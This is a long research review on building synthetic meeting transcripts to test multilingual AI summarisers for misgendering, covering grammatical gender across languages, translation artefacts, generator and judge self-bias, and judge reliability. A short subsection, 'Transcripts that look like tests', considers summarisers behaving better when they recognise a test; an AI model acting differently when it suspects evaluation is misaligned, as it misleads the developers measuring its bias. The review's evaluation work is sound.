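Russian singular past-tense verbs agree with the gender of the subject, even when the subject is "I", and so do adjectives like "ready". Spanish verbs don't show gender, but many adjectives do. Finnish has no gender agreement, and its pronoun "hän" means both "he" and "she".

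To keep Sasha's gender hidden, a Spanish writer can replace "estoy listo" with "ya puedo empezar" ("I can start now"). A Russian writer has to avoid the first-person past tense in Sasha's lines, which is much harder in a meeting where people report on last week's work. Sasha can say "otchyot gotov" ("the report is ready"), where the adjective agrees with the report, or talk about plans, but a project manager who never says "I did" will sound evasive.

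Sasha's colleagues also have to avoid revealing Sasha's gender. In Russian, a colleague who asks Sasha "did you finish?" with the informal "ty" has to choose a masculine or feminine verb. With the polite "vy", the verb is plural and doesn't show gender. But polite Russian often calls for a patronymic, a name formed from the father's, which does show it (Ivanovich for a man, Ivanovna for a woman). The number of clues therefore depends on how formal the meeting is.

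When a speaker's gender is meant to be clear, however, a Russian transcript will usually contain many more clues to it than a Finnish one, which should help the summariser avoid gender mistakes.

In Mandarin, "he" and "she" sound the same (*tā*) but have different written characters. A model writing a Mandarin transcript has to pick one, and may thereby give a clue to the person's gender that nobody listening to the conversation would have heard. In a transcript of a real meeting, the speech recogniser has to guess which character to use.

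### How often the summary has to choose

Summaries mostly report what named people did. "Sasha finished the report and is ready" doesn't reveal Sasha's gender in English or Finnish. In Spanish the adjective reveals it, and in Russian both the verb and the adjective do. A Russian summary can avoid revealing it with "Sasha soobshchayet, chto otchyot gotov" ("Sasha reports that the report is ready"), but this requires departing from the usual phrasing.

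Nobody seems to have counted how often such choices arise in summaries in different languages, but an invented example shows how much they could matter. Suppose each summary uses two past-tense verbs, one adjective and one subject pronoun for Sasha, and the summariser guesses a gender at 20% of the places where the usual wording would show one. If the guesses are independent, a summary with $n$ such places contains at least one guessed gender with probability $1 - 0.8^n$.

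| | Places that show gender | Summaries with a gender assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4 | 59% |
| English | 1 (the pronoun) | 20% |
| Spanish | 1 (the adjective) | 20% |
| Finnish | 0 | 0% |

The summariser is equally inclined to guess in all four languages, yet its score runs from 0% to 59%. (Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so it doesn't count.)

Finnish users get summaries that don't misgender Sasha, but finding no errors isn't evidence that the model makes fewer assumptions about people in Finnish. It may still take Sasha for a man and, for example, give Sasha's ideas more space. Counting errors per gendered word instead of per summary would make Russian and English easier to compare, but it wouldn't work for the Finnish summaries because they have no gendered words.

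*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) gives some idea of how much of a test can disappear this way. Each test item pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that goes against it, and in 15 items the two sentences differ only in a pronoun. After machine translation, the two sentences were identical in 14 items in Swahili, 13 in Spanish and 5 in Hindi, mostly because the pronoun no longer showed gender. If most of these were among the 15 pronoun items, hardly any of the 15 were still usable in Swahili or Spanish.

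### Writing directly in each language

Developers can have a model write each transcript in the target language from a shared scenario, as the Microsoft team did. This avoids mistranslation and lets the model choose local names. But a custom written into the scenario appears in every version. If a trainee openly contradicts a director, readers may find this normal in one country and shocking in another, and the summariser may treat the remark differently across languages.

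The quality of the writing also varies by language. For *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025) had small open models write casual dialogues in English and 28 other languages, with instructions to reflect the customs of each. GPT-4o rated the conversations from the best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on several criteria, and they averaged 4.7 out of 5 in Spanish, 4.5 in Russian, 3.6 in Finnish and 2.3 in Yoruba. The real gaps may be larger, since *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judge models tend to score the same content higher in languages with less training data.

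Volunteers rated samples in five of the languages. They gave the Spanish conversations 3.7, the lowest score of the five, although GPT-4o had rated them among the best. GPT-4o may have missed something, or the Spanish volunteers may have been stricter than the others. Checking whether transcripts are equally natural in two languages requires raters who apply the same standard, so measurement invariance is a problem here too.

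Larger models do better, though not equally well in every language. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, from models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The answers averaged 4.0 out of 5 for fluency and 3.9 for how well they fitted local expressions and customs. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) covers newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, writing Hindi, Kannada and Telugu in Latin letters. Native speakers rated 24 responses per language, and the scores averaged 9.4 out of 12 for Hindi, 7.1 for Kannada and 6.9 for Telugu. The faults included the wrong level of formality, odd word choices and sentences built like English ones. The sample is small, and writing these languages in Latin letters may be unusually hard for models, but the gap between Hindi and the other two is large.

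English phrasing can appear in a model's writing in other languages even when nothing has been translated. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell human translations from text by native speakers, then applied them to text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 had written directly in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. The generated text had some marks of translation in every language, but fewer in English than in the others. Since they appeared in English too, some of these marks are probably features of machine writing, but the excess in the other languages looks like the influence of English. The texts were parliamentary speeches and encyclopedia articles, so the effect in conversation may differ.

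This can affect a bias score as well as the style. Korean speakers told Sitaram and colleagues that people rarely use the words for "he" and "she" in everyday speech. If a model writing Korean uses pronouns as often as an English speaker would, its transcripts will contain clues to gender that a natural Korean meeting lacks, which will make the summariser's task easier.

### Translating from English

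Most bias researchers translate an English test. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares five languages using translated prompts. Translation keeps the content the same, at least in principle, and a developer needs to write only one set of meetings.

Translating an English transcript has a serious flaw as a way to test for misgendering. The English can easily leave Sasha's gender open, but "I finished the report" needs a masculine or feminine verb ending in Russian. If the translation program picks the masculine, Sasha becomes a man in the Russian transcript while the scenario still lists the gender as unstated. A rater who goes by the scenario will mark "he" in the summary as an unfounded assumption, although the summariser had good evidence for it.

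Translation also distorts names and forms of address. In Kumar's Google translations, the name "Ebony" became the word for the wood, and "African American" became "African". Claude Opus 5.5 checked all 2,497 translations and judged 69% fully faithful. The figure for Korean was 55%, mostly because the two sentences in a pair had different levels of politeness. In a meeting transcript, the wrong level of politeness could make a manager sound like a subordinate.

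Even a correct translation can be the wrong test, because translated text keeps traces of its source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones. A summariser may therefore do better on a transcript translated into Finnish than on one from a meeting held in Finnish.

### Matching the inputs

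A more careful method is to match the features that affect the result. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from 354 recorded English conversations with an AI assistant. The team adapted each turn into nine other languages, referring to the earlier turns to keep names and references consistent. They kept the hesitations, false starts and self-corrections because these test whether the assistant can follow a speaker who asks for five sticks of butter, then ten, then five again. If they couldn't adapt a conversation reliably in one language, they removed it from all ten.

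The benchmark tests memory and instruction-following, not bias, and its non-English speech is synthetic. Its rule for removing conversations would be awkward in a test of misgendering, because a scenario with a hidden gender that doesn't work in Russian would also have to be removed from the English and Finnish sets, where it does work. Closely matching conversations across languages also copies the original speakers' habits, but Turkish or Japanese speakers may correct themselves at different points in a sentence or in different ways.

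For misgendering, it would probably be most useful to match the number of clues to each person's gender. A developer could allow three per speaker in every language, counting verb endings, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". That would make it fairer to compare how well the summariser uses the clues, but it would remove a real difference, because Russian meetings contain more clues than Finnish ones. To learn what users in each country experience, the developer needs to keep the natural number of clues.

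None of the three methods is likely to produce the full range of ways people talk at work. Models and translators tend to write the standard language, while many offices use dialect or switch between languages in mid-sentence. Nobody seems to have measured how much dialect and language switching generated meetings leave out. Sitaram and colleagues point out that Flemish is more gendered than standard Dutch, so a test in standard Dutch could miss gender mistakes that users in Flanders would see.

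### Emergency calls in English and Mandarin

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present one of the clearest reports of bias differing by language. They gave 11 models short statements by invented 911 callers and asked them to give each call a priority from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each of the 15 scenarios came in two versions. In the gender scenarios, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other. In the rest, one version either added a sign that someone was Muslim or described the suspect as a Black man.

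The bias score is the difference in average priority between the two versions, ignoring its direction.

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All scenarios | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The overall averages are nearly equal in English and Mandarin, but gender bias is about twice as large in Mandarin and race bias about twice as large in English. In Guey and colleagues' own figures, race ranks above gender in English and below it in Mandarin, although they write that the three categories rank the same in both languages.

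The team calls the texts transcripts but mentions neither recordings nor a model that wrote them. A certified interpreter produced the Mandarin versions and replaced the streets, places and institutions with Chinese ones. Gross mistranslation is therefore unlikely, but the two versions of a call differ in setting as well as language. A caller who says that a Black man followed her home is describing something less ordinary in a Chinese city than in an American one, and a model might respond to that difference.

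There are also only five gender scenarios, and two showed no significant effect in either language. The gap comes from the other three, in which someone follows the caller home, a neighbour has bruises, or a thief takes only underwear from a laundry room. In all three, the models gave the female version a higher priority on average, and the difference was larger in Mandarin. The underwear theft alone accounts for about 40% of the gap. Its effect was 0.167 in Mandarin and about a tenth of that in English, so the wording of a single call could considerably affect the result.

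Wording matters especially because the models showed almost no bias unless the right priority was unclear. The average score was 0.207 for ambiguous calls and 0.015 for calls about violence in progress. A Mandarin version that described the danger slightly less clearly would raise the score even if the models were equally biased in both languages.

The audit shows that these models treat women and men differently in these Mandarin texts, and more so than in the English versions. It doesn't show whether the larger difference in Mandarin comes from the language, the setting or the wording. Testing Mandarin texts with American places and English texts with Chinese places would separate the effect of language from that of setting. Testing a second interpreter's version would show how much the result depends on the wording.

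### Decisions and summaries in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested summaries as well as decisions. Each of their 70 original English texts gave arguments for and against a request, such as a loan or a visa. Claude 2 wrote the texts and human evaluators helped refine them. Huijzer and Chen removed references to the United States, had Claude 3 translate the texts into Dutch and had a reviewer check the result. Then they varied the applicant's age, gender and background and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for a yes or no.

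Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans when the text stated these attributes. The pattern was similar in the two languages, but the differences between groups were generally larger in Dutch.

The languages already differed before any comparison between groups. With the attributes stated, GPT-3.5 gave "yes" an average probability of 53% in English and 79% in Dutch. This affects the measured bias, because the same push towards "yes" changes a probability less when it is already high. If being a woman adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of a "yes", the probability $p$ rises by roughly

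$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p(1 - p).$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, that comes to 5.0 percentage points at 53% and 3.3 points at 79%. A tester would find less bias in Dutch when reporting percentage points, but no difference between the languages when reporting log-odds.

Dropping the requests with near-certain answers, as Huijzer and Chen did for some figures, also makes languages harder to compare. For GPT-4o with stated attributes, this filter kept 18 of the 70 requests in English and only 10 in Dutch. The gap between the most and least favoured backgrounds rose from 2.6 to 10.2 points in English and from 3.7 to 19.5 in Dutch. The filtered gaps make Dutch look far worse, but they come from different sets of requests.

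In the summary experiment, the models summarized the same texts, and a script masked words about the applicant's age, gender and background. The models then made their decisions from the masked summaries. The applicant's attributes had almost no significant effect in either language. This is mildly reassuring about which facts the models select, but the texts averaged 120 words and concerned one applicant, so the models didn't have to divide space among several people, as they would in a meeting summary. The test also couldn't detect misgendering, because the script masked the words that would have shown it.

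The languages still differed in a way unrelated to bias. In the team's regression estimates for stated attributes, GPT-4o had about an 88% chance of approving a typical request from a 65-year-old European-American man in either language when it read the full text. When it read the summary, the chance was about 49% in English and 80% in Dutch. Something about the summaries, the masking or the translation made the Dutch requests more persuasive.

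### Low scores and weak language skills

Two further studies used machine-translated test items and found opposite patterns. In *Automated and Augmented Evaluation of Bias in LLMs*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues asked four models questions such as whether one gender is inferior to another, and counted the acceptable answers. The models passed 75.6% of the tests in English, 65.0% in Catalan and 61.1% in Luxembourgish, which suggests more bias in smaller languages. Kumar measured how strongly ten small open models preferred stereotyped sentences, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The average was 0.536 in English, 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili, which suggests less bias outside English.

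Both patterns could appear without any difference in prejudice. Buscemi and colleagues scored answers by looking for expected keywords, so a harmless but clumsy or unusual answer in Luxembourgish could fail. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also translated the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

Kumar found that, despite the lower averages, the models' preferences were about as strong in most other languages as in English, since their scores for individual items were about as far from 0.5. But the models preferred different sentences. The correlation between an item's English and translated scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 when the item was reworded in English. Counting only faithful translations raised the correlation only to 0.27. Preferences in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a model with strong prejudices can score close to neutral. The data can't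 show whether the models hold different stereotypes in Hindi or whether translation changed what the items express.

Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by about 0.008, so a change of wording could produce a gap as large as the Spanish one of 0.007, but the Hindi gap of 0.030 is clearly larger. Developers of meeting tests could run a similar check by having the model write every scenario twice in each language and comparing the scores. If the share of summaries with a gender assumption differs by ten points between two Spanish versions of the same 20 scenarios, a ten-point gap between Spanish and Russian may only reflect wording. The check wouldn't reveal differences due to grammar, which affect both versions alike.

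## Experiments on models that write, check and grade the tests

In the misgendering study, GPT-4o wrote the transcripts, checked them, summarised them and scored the summaries. Giving one model every job is cheap, but it can distort a bias test. The model may write its own stereotypes into the transcripts, which may also be easier for it to summarise than for other models. It may score summaries more leniently in some languages than in others, or when they are its own.

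### Stereotypes in generated dialogue

In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for two lines of dialogue between two women, two men, or a woman and a man. They collected 100 dialogues per pairing in each of six languages and had GPT models sort them by topic. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Topic and language | Two women | Woman speaks first to man | Man speaks first to woman | Two men |
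|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, English | 43% | 7% | 11% | 58% |
| Complaints, English | 0% | 39% | 7% | 6% |
| Affection, Chinese | 0% | 0% | 68% | 2% |
| Appearance, Japanese | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Appearance, English | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of women discussed appearance in 41% to 51% of their Chinese, Japanese and Korean dialogues, but in only 8% or 9% of their English, French and Spanish ones. Because the same instruction produced quite different conversations, comparing their summaries across languages would partly mean comparing topics. However, GPT-4 had to invent the topics, and a scenario about a product launch would have left it much less freedom.

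Newer studies look at which kinds of people models cast in which jobs. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) covers more than 1.5 million invented people in 41 occupations. It reports that in the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same one. Gemini varied more, but still gave over 90% of workers the same gender in 20 of the 41 occupations. A developer who lets such a model choose the cast can hardly separate the effects of gender from those of occupation.

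The developer can't assume that the casting follows stereotypes, either. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers had the opposite gender from the majority in US labour statistics. Women make up 23% of American chefs, yet all four models made most of their chefs women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations and found a similar mixture. *Who Gets the Mic?* (2025) found no strong gender bias in Bark, a speech model that picks a voice to suit the text. Bark gave "CEO" a woman's voice, for example. When testers turn transcripts into audio, the voices may therefore introduce less gender bias than the casting.

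Models also reuse the same names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tests remedies on 44,782 generated stories, including banning 20 names and limiting how often each model may use a name. Repetition matters in a bias test because a summariser that handles "Sarah" and "James" correctly in 500 meetings may still fail on less common names.

Nobody seems to have measured how much women and men speak in generated meetings. The closest figures come from *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025), which covers about 929,000 instances of characters speaking or listening in shows. Male characters were speaking in 33.0% of their instances and female characters in 28.7%. Models trained on scripts like these may well reproduce the difference.

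### When women speak less in the transcript

Unequal speaking time can make a fair summariser look biased. Suppose the summariser writes one sentence for every 300 words, whoever says them. If the women in a generated meeting say 1,200 words and the men 1,800, the women get four sentences and the men six. A tester who counts sentences would report bias against women.

Speaking time can also hide real bias:

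| | Women's words | Men's words | Sentences about women | Sentences about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair summariser | 1,200 | 1,800 | 4 | 6 |
| Biased summariser | 1,800 | 1,200 | 5 | 5 |

The biased summariser writes one sentence about a man for every 240 words he says, but only one for every 360 words a woman says. Its summaries look balanced because the women in these transcripts talk more.

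Software can equalise speaking shares by counting each speaker's words and sending the draft back to the model until the shares are equal. But equal word counts don't guarantee equal content. If the model has the men announce decisions while the women ask questions, a good summary will still mention the men more. Equal shares also make it impossible to test how the summariser treats quiet people.

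Swapping the speakers' genders works better. Suppose that a summary gives the person in role A an amount of space $s_A$, the person in role B an amount $s_B$, and a woman an extra amount $b$, which is negative if the summariser is biased against women. With a woman in role A and a man in role B, the woman's lead is $s_A + b - s_B$. After the swap, it is $s_B + b - s_A$. The average of the two is

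$$\frac{(s_A + b - s_B) + (s_B + b - s_A)}{2} = b,$$

so differences in speaking time and content cancel out. This assumes that the bias is the same in both roles, which the tester can check by swapping genders in many different meetings.

A swap has to change every clue to gender, including pronouns and, in a language like Russian, verb endings, so a native speaker should check the result. Clues may also remain in what people talk about. For *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), readers judged the gender that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 conveyed in conversations. Even when the prompts asked for a masculine manner, readers placed conversations about relationships and sport at opposite ends of the gender scale. If a model gives Maria typically feminine lines, renaming her Mario leaves those lines in place, so the swap measures the effect of the name and grammar but not of a speaker's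 style.

Developers can plan the cast so that style doesn't correlate with gender. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), six models wrote 23,400 short narratives that combined male and female characters with 50 jobs and 18 personality conditions. A meeting test could use a smaller version of this design, so that the agreeable participants aren't always women.

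With a large collection, developers can also screen the finished text. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely words for different groups were associated with stereotyped words in synthetic text in ten Indian languages, using numerical representations of words trained on that text. This method wouldn't work with 20 transcripts per language, because they contain far too few words to train on.

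### Tests that suit the model that wrote them

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied tests of search engines, which consist of queries and labels for how relevant each document is to each query. Their collection had 51 queries from people, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older Google model. Both human experts and GPT-4 labelled the documents, and some of the search engines used GPT or T5 models.

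GPT-4's labels averaged about 0.28 points higher than the experts' on a four-point scale and slightly favoured GPT-based search engines. Those engines gained 0.032 more in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, than engines that used neither model. On another common measure they gained 0.018 more, which could easily have been chance. The search engines' ranking changed less than their scores, so Rahmani and colleagues consider synthetic tests safer for comparing systems than for measuring how good a system is.

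The statistical model tests whether GPT-4 favours related models when it acts as a judge, but has no term for whether the queries GPT-4 writes also favour them. The evidence that they do comes from charts based on only 18 queries. Other researchers have since properly separated the roles of query writer and judge.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language pair, then had all three models translate all the texts. They ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3 and defined a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means a model does better on its own test. The table shows averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

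| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The model writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model did both jobs, it ranked itself first every time. A separate scoring program supplied the ranks in the first row, so the bias there can't come from a judge that favours its own family. That bias is small, at most a quarter of a place.

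The bias depended heavily on the language. Claude's self-bias as writer and judge was −0.62 for translation from Bemba into English and +0.14 for translation from English into Bemba, where it wrote the source texts in English. The models wrote varied English, but in Bemba and Aymara each reused its own narrow set of phrases. In a second experiment, with chatbot questions, the bias was close to zero in English and Korean except for GPT-4.1, which ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

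This makes comparisons between languages less reliable. If GPT-4o writes the transcripts and a GPT-4o summariser is under test, the summariser may have an advantage in Welsh that it lacks in Spanish. A lower error rate in Welsh would then be weak evidence about fairness. Comparing two versions of one summariser is safer, because both have much the same advantage.

Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by discarding repetitive texts. When they used only the 50 texts least like the rest of a model's output, Claude's self-bias as a writer disappeared, and that of GPT-4.1 and Gemini was about a third lower than on the 50 most repetitive texts. They also found that self-bias hardly matters when the models being tested are much weaker than the one that writes the test.

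### Why predictable text may be easier to summarise

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its own text tends to be predictable to it. Researchers measure this with perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word $w_i$, given the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

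Low perplexity may help a summariser because models handle familiar patterns most reliably. Suppose that when Claude writes a meeting transcript, someone nearly always names a colleague just before that colleague accepts a task. A Claude summariser may easily identify the right person because the name appears where Claude would have put it. In a recorded meeting, the name may have come up ten minutes earlier or not at all.

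Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in an extreme form. When a model had written garbled, repetitive text, it translated that text better than the other models did.

For ordinary text, the effect of style seems small. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write maths and general knowledge tests, then take all the tests. They divided each model's score by the average of the seven, so a model that gets 66% when the average is 60% has a relative score of 1.10. The models' relative scores were on average 0.103 higher in maths and 0.058 higher in general knowledge on tests they had written themselves than on tests made by people.

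The team then looked for the causes one at a time. When a model only reworded human questions in its own style, its relative score rose by 0.021 in maths and 0.006 in general knowledge. Wrong answer keys had a much larger effect, adding 0.092 in maths and 0.055 in general knowledge. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when it takes the test, and so gets credit for a wrong answer.

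A misgendering test should mostly avoid the answer-key problem, since the scenario fixes the genders and native speakers can check them. A test of whether summaries report decisions correctly may still have the problem, because OSynth's list of decisions comes from Claude's reading of the transcript. If Claude misread a passage when making the list, a Claude summariser that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

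Yuan and colleagues recommend combining tests written by several models. Their full method raised the correlation between scores on generated and human tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The models also reworded one another's questions and corrected one another's answers, so the improvement doesn't come from combining tests alone. A developer who wants to compare summarisers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have each company's models write a third of the meeting transcripts, then check whether the ranking depends on which company's models wrote them.

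### Judges across languages

Judge models can give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models reference answers for five tasks, with the same content in several languages. Across 25 languages, agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, with each language counted as a rater.

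Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) warn in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are good, so that figure may be less alarming than it sounds. Fu and Liu's results show how much this matters. The agreement percentages below follow from their acceptance rates and kappas.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
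|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o had a much higher kappa than GPT-3.5, but its verdict changed with the language in about one case in five, compared with one in 25 for GPT-3.5. The result for summaries is more worrying. GPT-4o also did worse when it had to grade from 1 to 5, with a kappa of 0.28, so developers should ask judges yes-or-no questions when they can.

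A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 for one judge on six datasets. The judge was right only 56% of the time on the dataset with the highest kappa, and the kappa was 0.24 on the dataset where it was most accurate, at 74%.

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, used generated conversations, which makes their study more relevant to meetings. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same settings, and GPT-5 mini scored them. If the judge works equally well in each language, it should rank the six models in a similar order across languages. Chung and Freienthal compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report high values for grammar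 and readability but near-zero values for coherence, and conclude that judgements of coherence don't carry over between languages.

The average scores in the same paper don't support this conclusion. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence scores, followed by the larger Llama model and Mixtral. Only models next to each other in the ranking swap places between languages. Those averages give a tau of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Unless the team's calculation captures something lost in the averages, its judge ranked the models consistently.

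The study's human ratings are more useful. Three native speakers rated 100 Estonian dialogues, though their agreement on coherence was low (kappa 0.39). They found the dialogues mostly logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English. Some customers' names changed during the conversation, which would invalidate a test of who gets credit for what.

Mehrabi and colleagues had four open models score human-written texts in 27 languages, with up to nine kinds of prompt. They suggest that the choice of judge matters more than the language, at least for summaries, where it accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, compared with 6% for the kind of prompt and 3% for the language. Translating the instructions into the language of the text, while keeping the text the same, raised the scores Gemma gave by 0.83 points out of 5 on average and lowered Aya's by 0.32, with a drop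 of 2.16 in Yoruba.

A score of 4.2 from a judge model therefore means little by itself, yet few researchers compare judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) identifies 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings but lists only one that combined the verdicts of several judges.

### Judges from the writer's family

Models also tend to prefer their own work. When the three models in the experiment by Xu and colleagues judged English translations of texts written by people, each ranked its own translations 0.30 to 0.44 places higher than the other models ranked them. GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias here than when it was both writer and judge, so the effects of the two roles don't simply add together.

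The OSynth results also suggest caution when using models to check transcripts. A Claude judge typically accepted Claude's drafts after one round, while a Gemini judge kept objecting. Porada and colleagues attribute the difference to the model family, but Gemini may just be the stricter judge. To rule this out, the team would have needed to test it on Gemini's own transcripts.

A second judge also helps with grading. Claude wrote OSynth's meetings, and an OpenAI system summarized them with and without extra material such as emails and slides. Claude then scored the summaries. To check its scores, the team had Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, grade the same summaries and task lists on the same five-point scales.

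| Improvement with extra material | Claude as judge | Qwen3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Description of tasks | 3.49 to 3.96 | 3.87 to 4.05 |
| Coherence of summary | 4.60 to 4.91 | Almost none, at 5.00 |

Both judges scored the task descriptions higher with the extra material, but Qwen3's scores rose less than half as much. Scores for faithfulness to the meeting also rose with both judges. Qwen3 gave almost every summary full marks for coherence, so it couldn't detect any improvement there. In a bias test, two judges could agree that a guardrail helps but disagree about how much, and a judge that passes almost everything could miss the benefit.

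### How many summaries people need to score

Judges from different model families can still miss the same mistakes, so people have to score at least some of the summaries. Suppose that 20% of the summaries in each of two languages contain a gender mistake. A judge catches 90% of the mistakes in one language and 60% in the other, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct summaries in both. The measured rates will be 22% and 16%, although the true rates are equal.

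A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct for this. If $q$ is the rate that the judge reports, $s$ the share of real mistakes it catches and $f$ the share of correct summaries it wrongly flags, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

To get $s$ and $f$, the tester needs people to score a separate random sample of summaries for each language. Each sample has to include summaries that the judge passed, because those are where any missed mistakes would be.

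The sample must also be fairly large. To estimate $s$ to within about 10 percentage points when it is near 75%, people must find about 72 real mistakes. At a 20% error rate, they must read about 360 summaries per language to find that many. So a sample saves work only in a big test. With 20 transcripts per language, native speakers may as well score everything, as they did in the Microsoft study.

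### Transcripts that look like tests

A summariser might also behave better on a transcript that it takes for a test. A transcript that makes two people's genders obvious but carefully hides a third person's can look like a test, and a model that recognised this might avoid guesses about gender that it would make in ordinary use.

The most relevant evidence on whether models can recognize synthetic meetings is OSynth's trial, in which GPT-5.4 judged nearly all the meetings to be real, whether or not they were synthetic. The trial didn't test for bias, though, and a meeting written to test misgendering may be easier to spot. Porada and colleagues also didn't check whether summaries change when a model suspects a test.

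The nearest evidence on gender is Gao and Kreiss's finding that mentioning gender in a prompt can change the pronouns a model chooses. This shows that models respond to hints about what a task is for, but not that they recognise tests. No one appears to have examined whether a summariser misgenders fewer people when its input suggests a test. A developer could test this by summarising the same transcripts twice, once with an ordinary calendar entry attached and once with a label identifying them as part of a benchmark. Neither the entry nor the label should mention gender, since that alone could change the result.

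## Whether synthetic tests give the same results as natural data

Researchers can check whether a synthetic test is trustworthy by running the same test on natural data and comparing the results. They have done this for short texts and for speech, but hardly at all for meetings. The agreement they report ranges from nearly perfect to none, partly because they measured different kinds of agreement.

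### Names in generated and natural sentences

The best evidence for synthetic tests comes from *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), which tested whether language models judge the same statement differently depending on which politician, company or country it names. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, each with a placeholder for the name. In one sentence, X publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners check them. The model under test then labels X "credible" or "not credible". The sentence contains enough information to choose a label, so the label should be the same whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

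The team calculates each name's bias score in four steps. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. Each label gets a weight, with higher weights for more favourable labels. "Credible" counts 2 and "not credible" counts 1.
2. The score for one sentence is the average weight, using the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "credible" a 10% chance for Sweden, Sweden scores $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.10$.
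3. The team compares this with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence. If the countries average 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, Sweden's standardised score is $(1.10 - 1.06)/0.02 = 2$.
4. The name's bias score is the average of its standardised scores over all $n$ sentences:

$$\Delta(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(e,j) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $s(e,j)$ is the score of name $e$ in sentence $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that sentence's scores across all names.

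Elbouanani and colleagues took between 383 and 1,200 natural sentences from each of four datasets and replaced the names with placeholders. They generated a matching synthetic set for each dataset, scored every name on both sets and calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores. The correlation is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. The table gives the range of correlations across English, Russian and Chinese for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.

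| Natural sentences | Names | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Politicians | 0.93–0.98 | 0.89–0.95 |
| News articles | Parties | 0.95–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tweets | Politicians | 0.90–0.93 | 0.86–0.93 |
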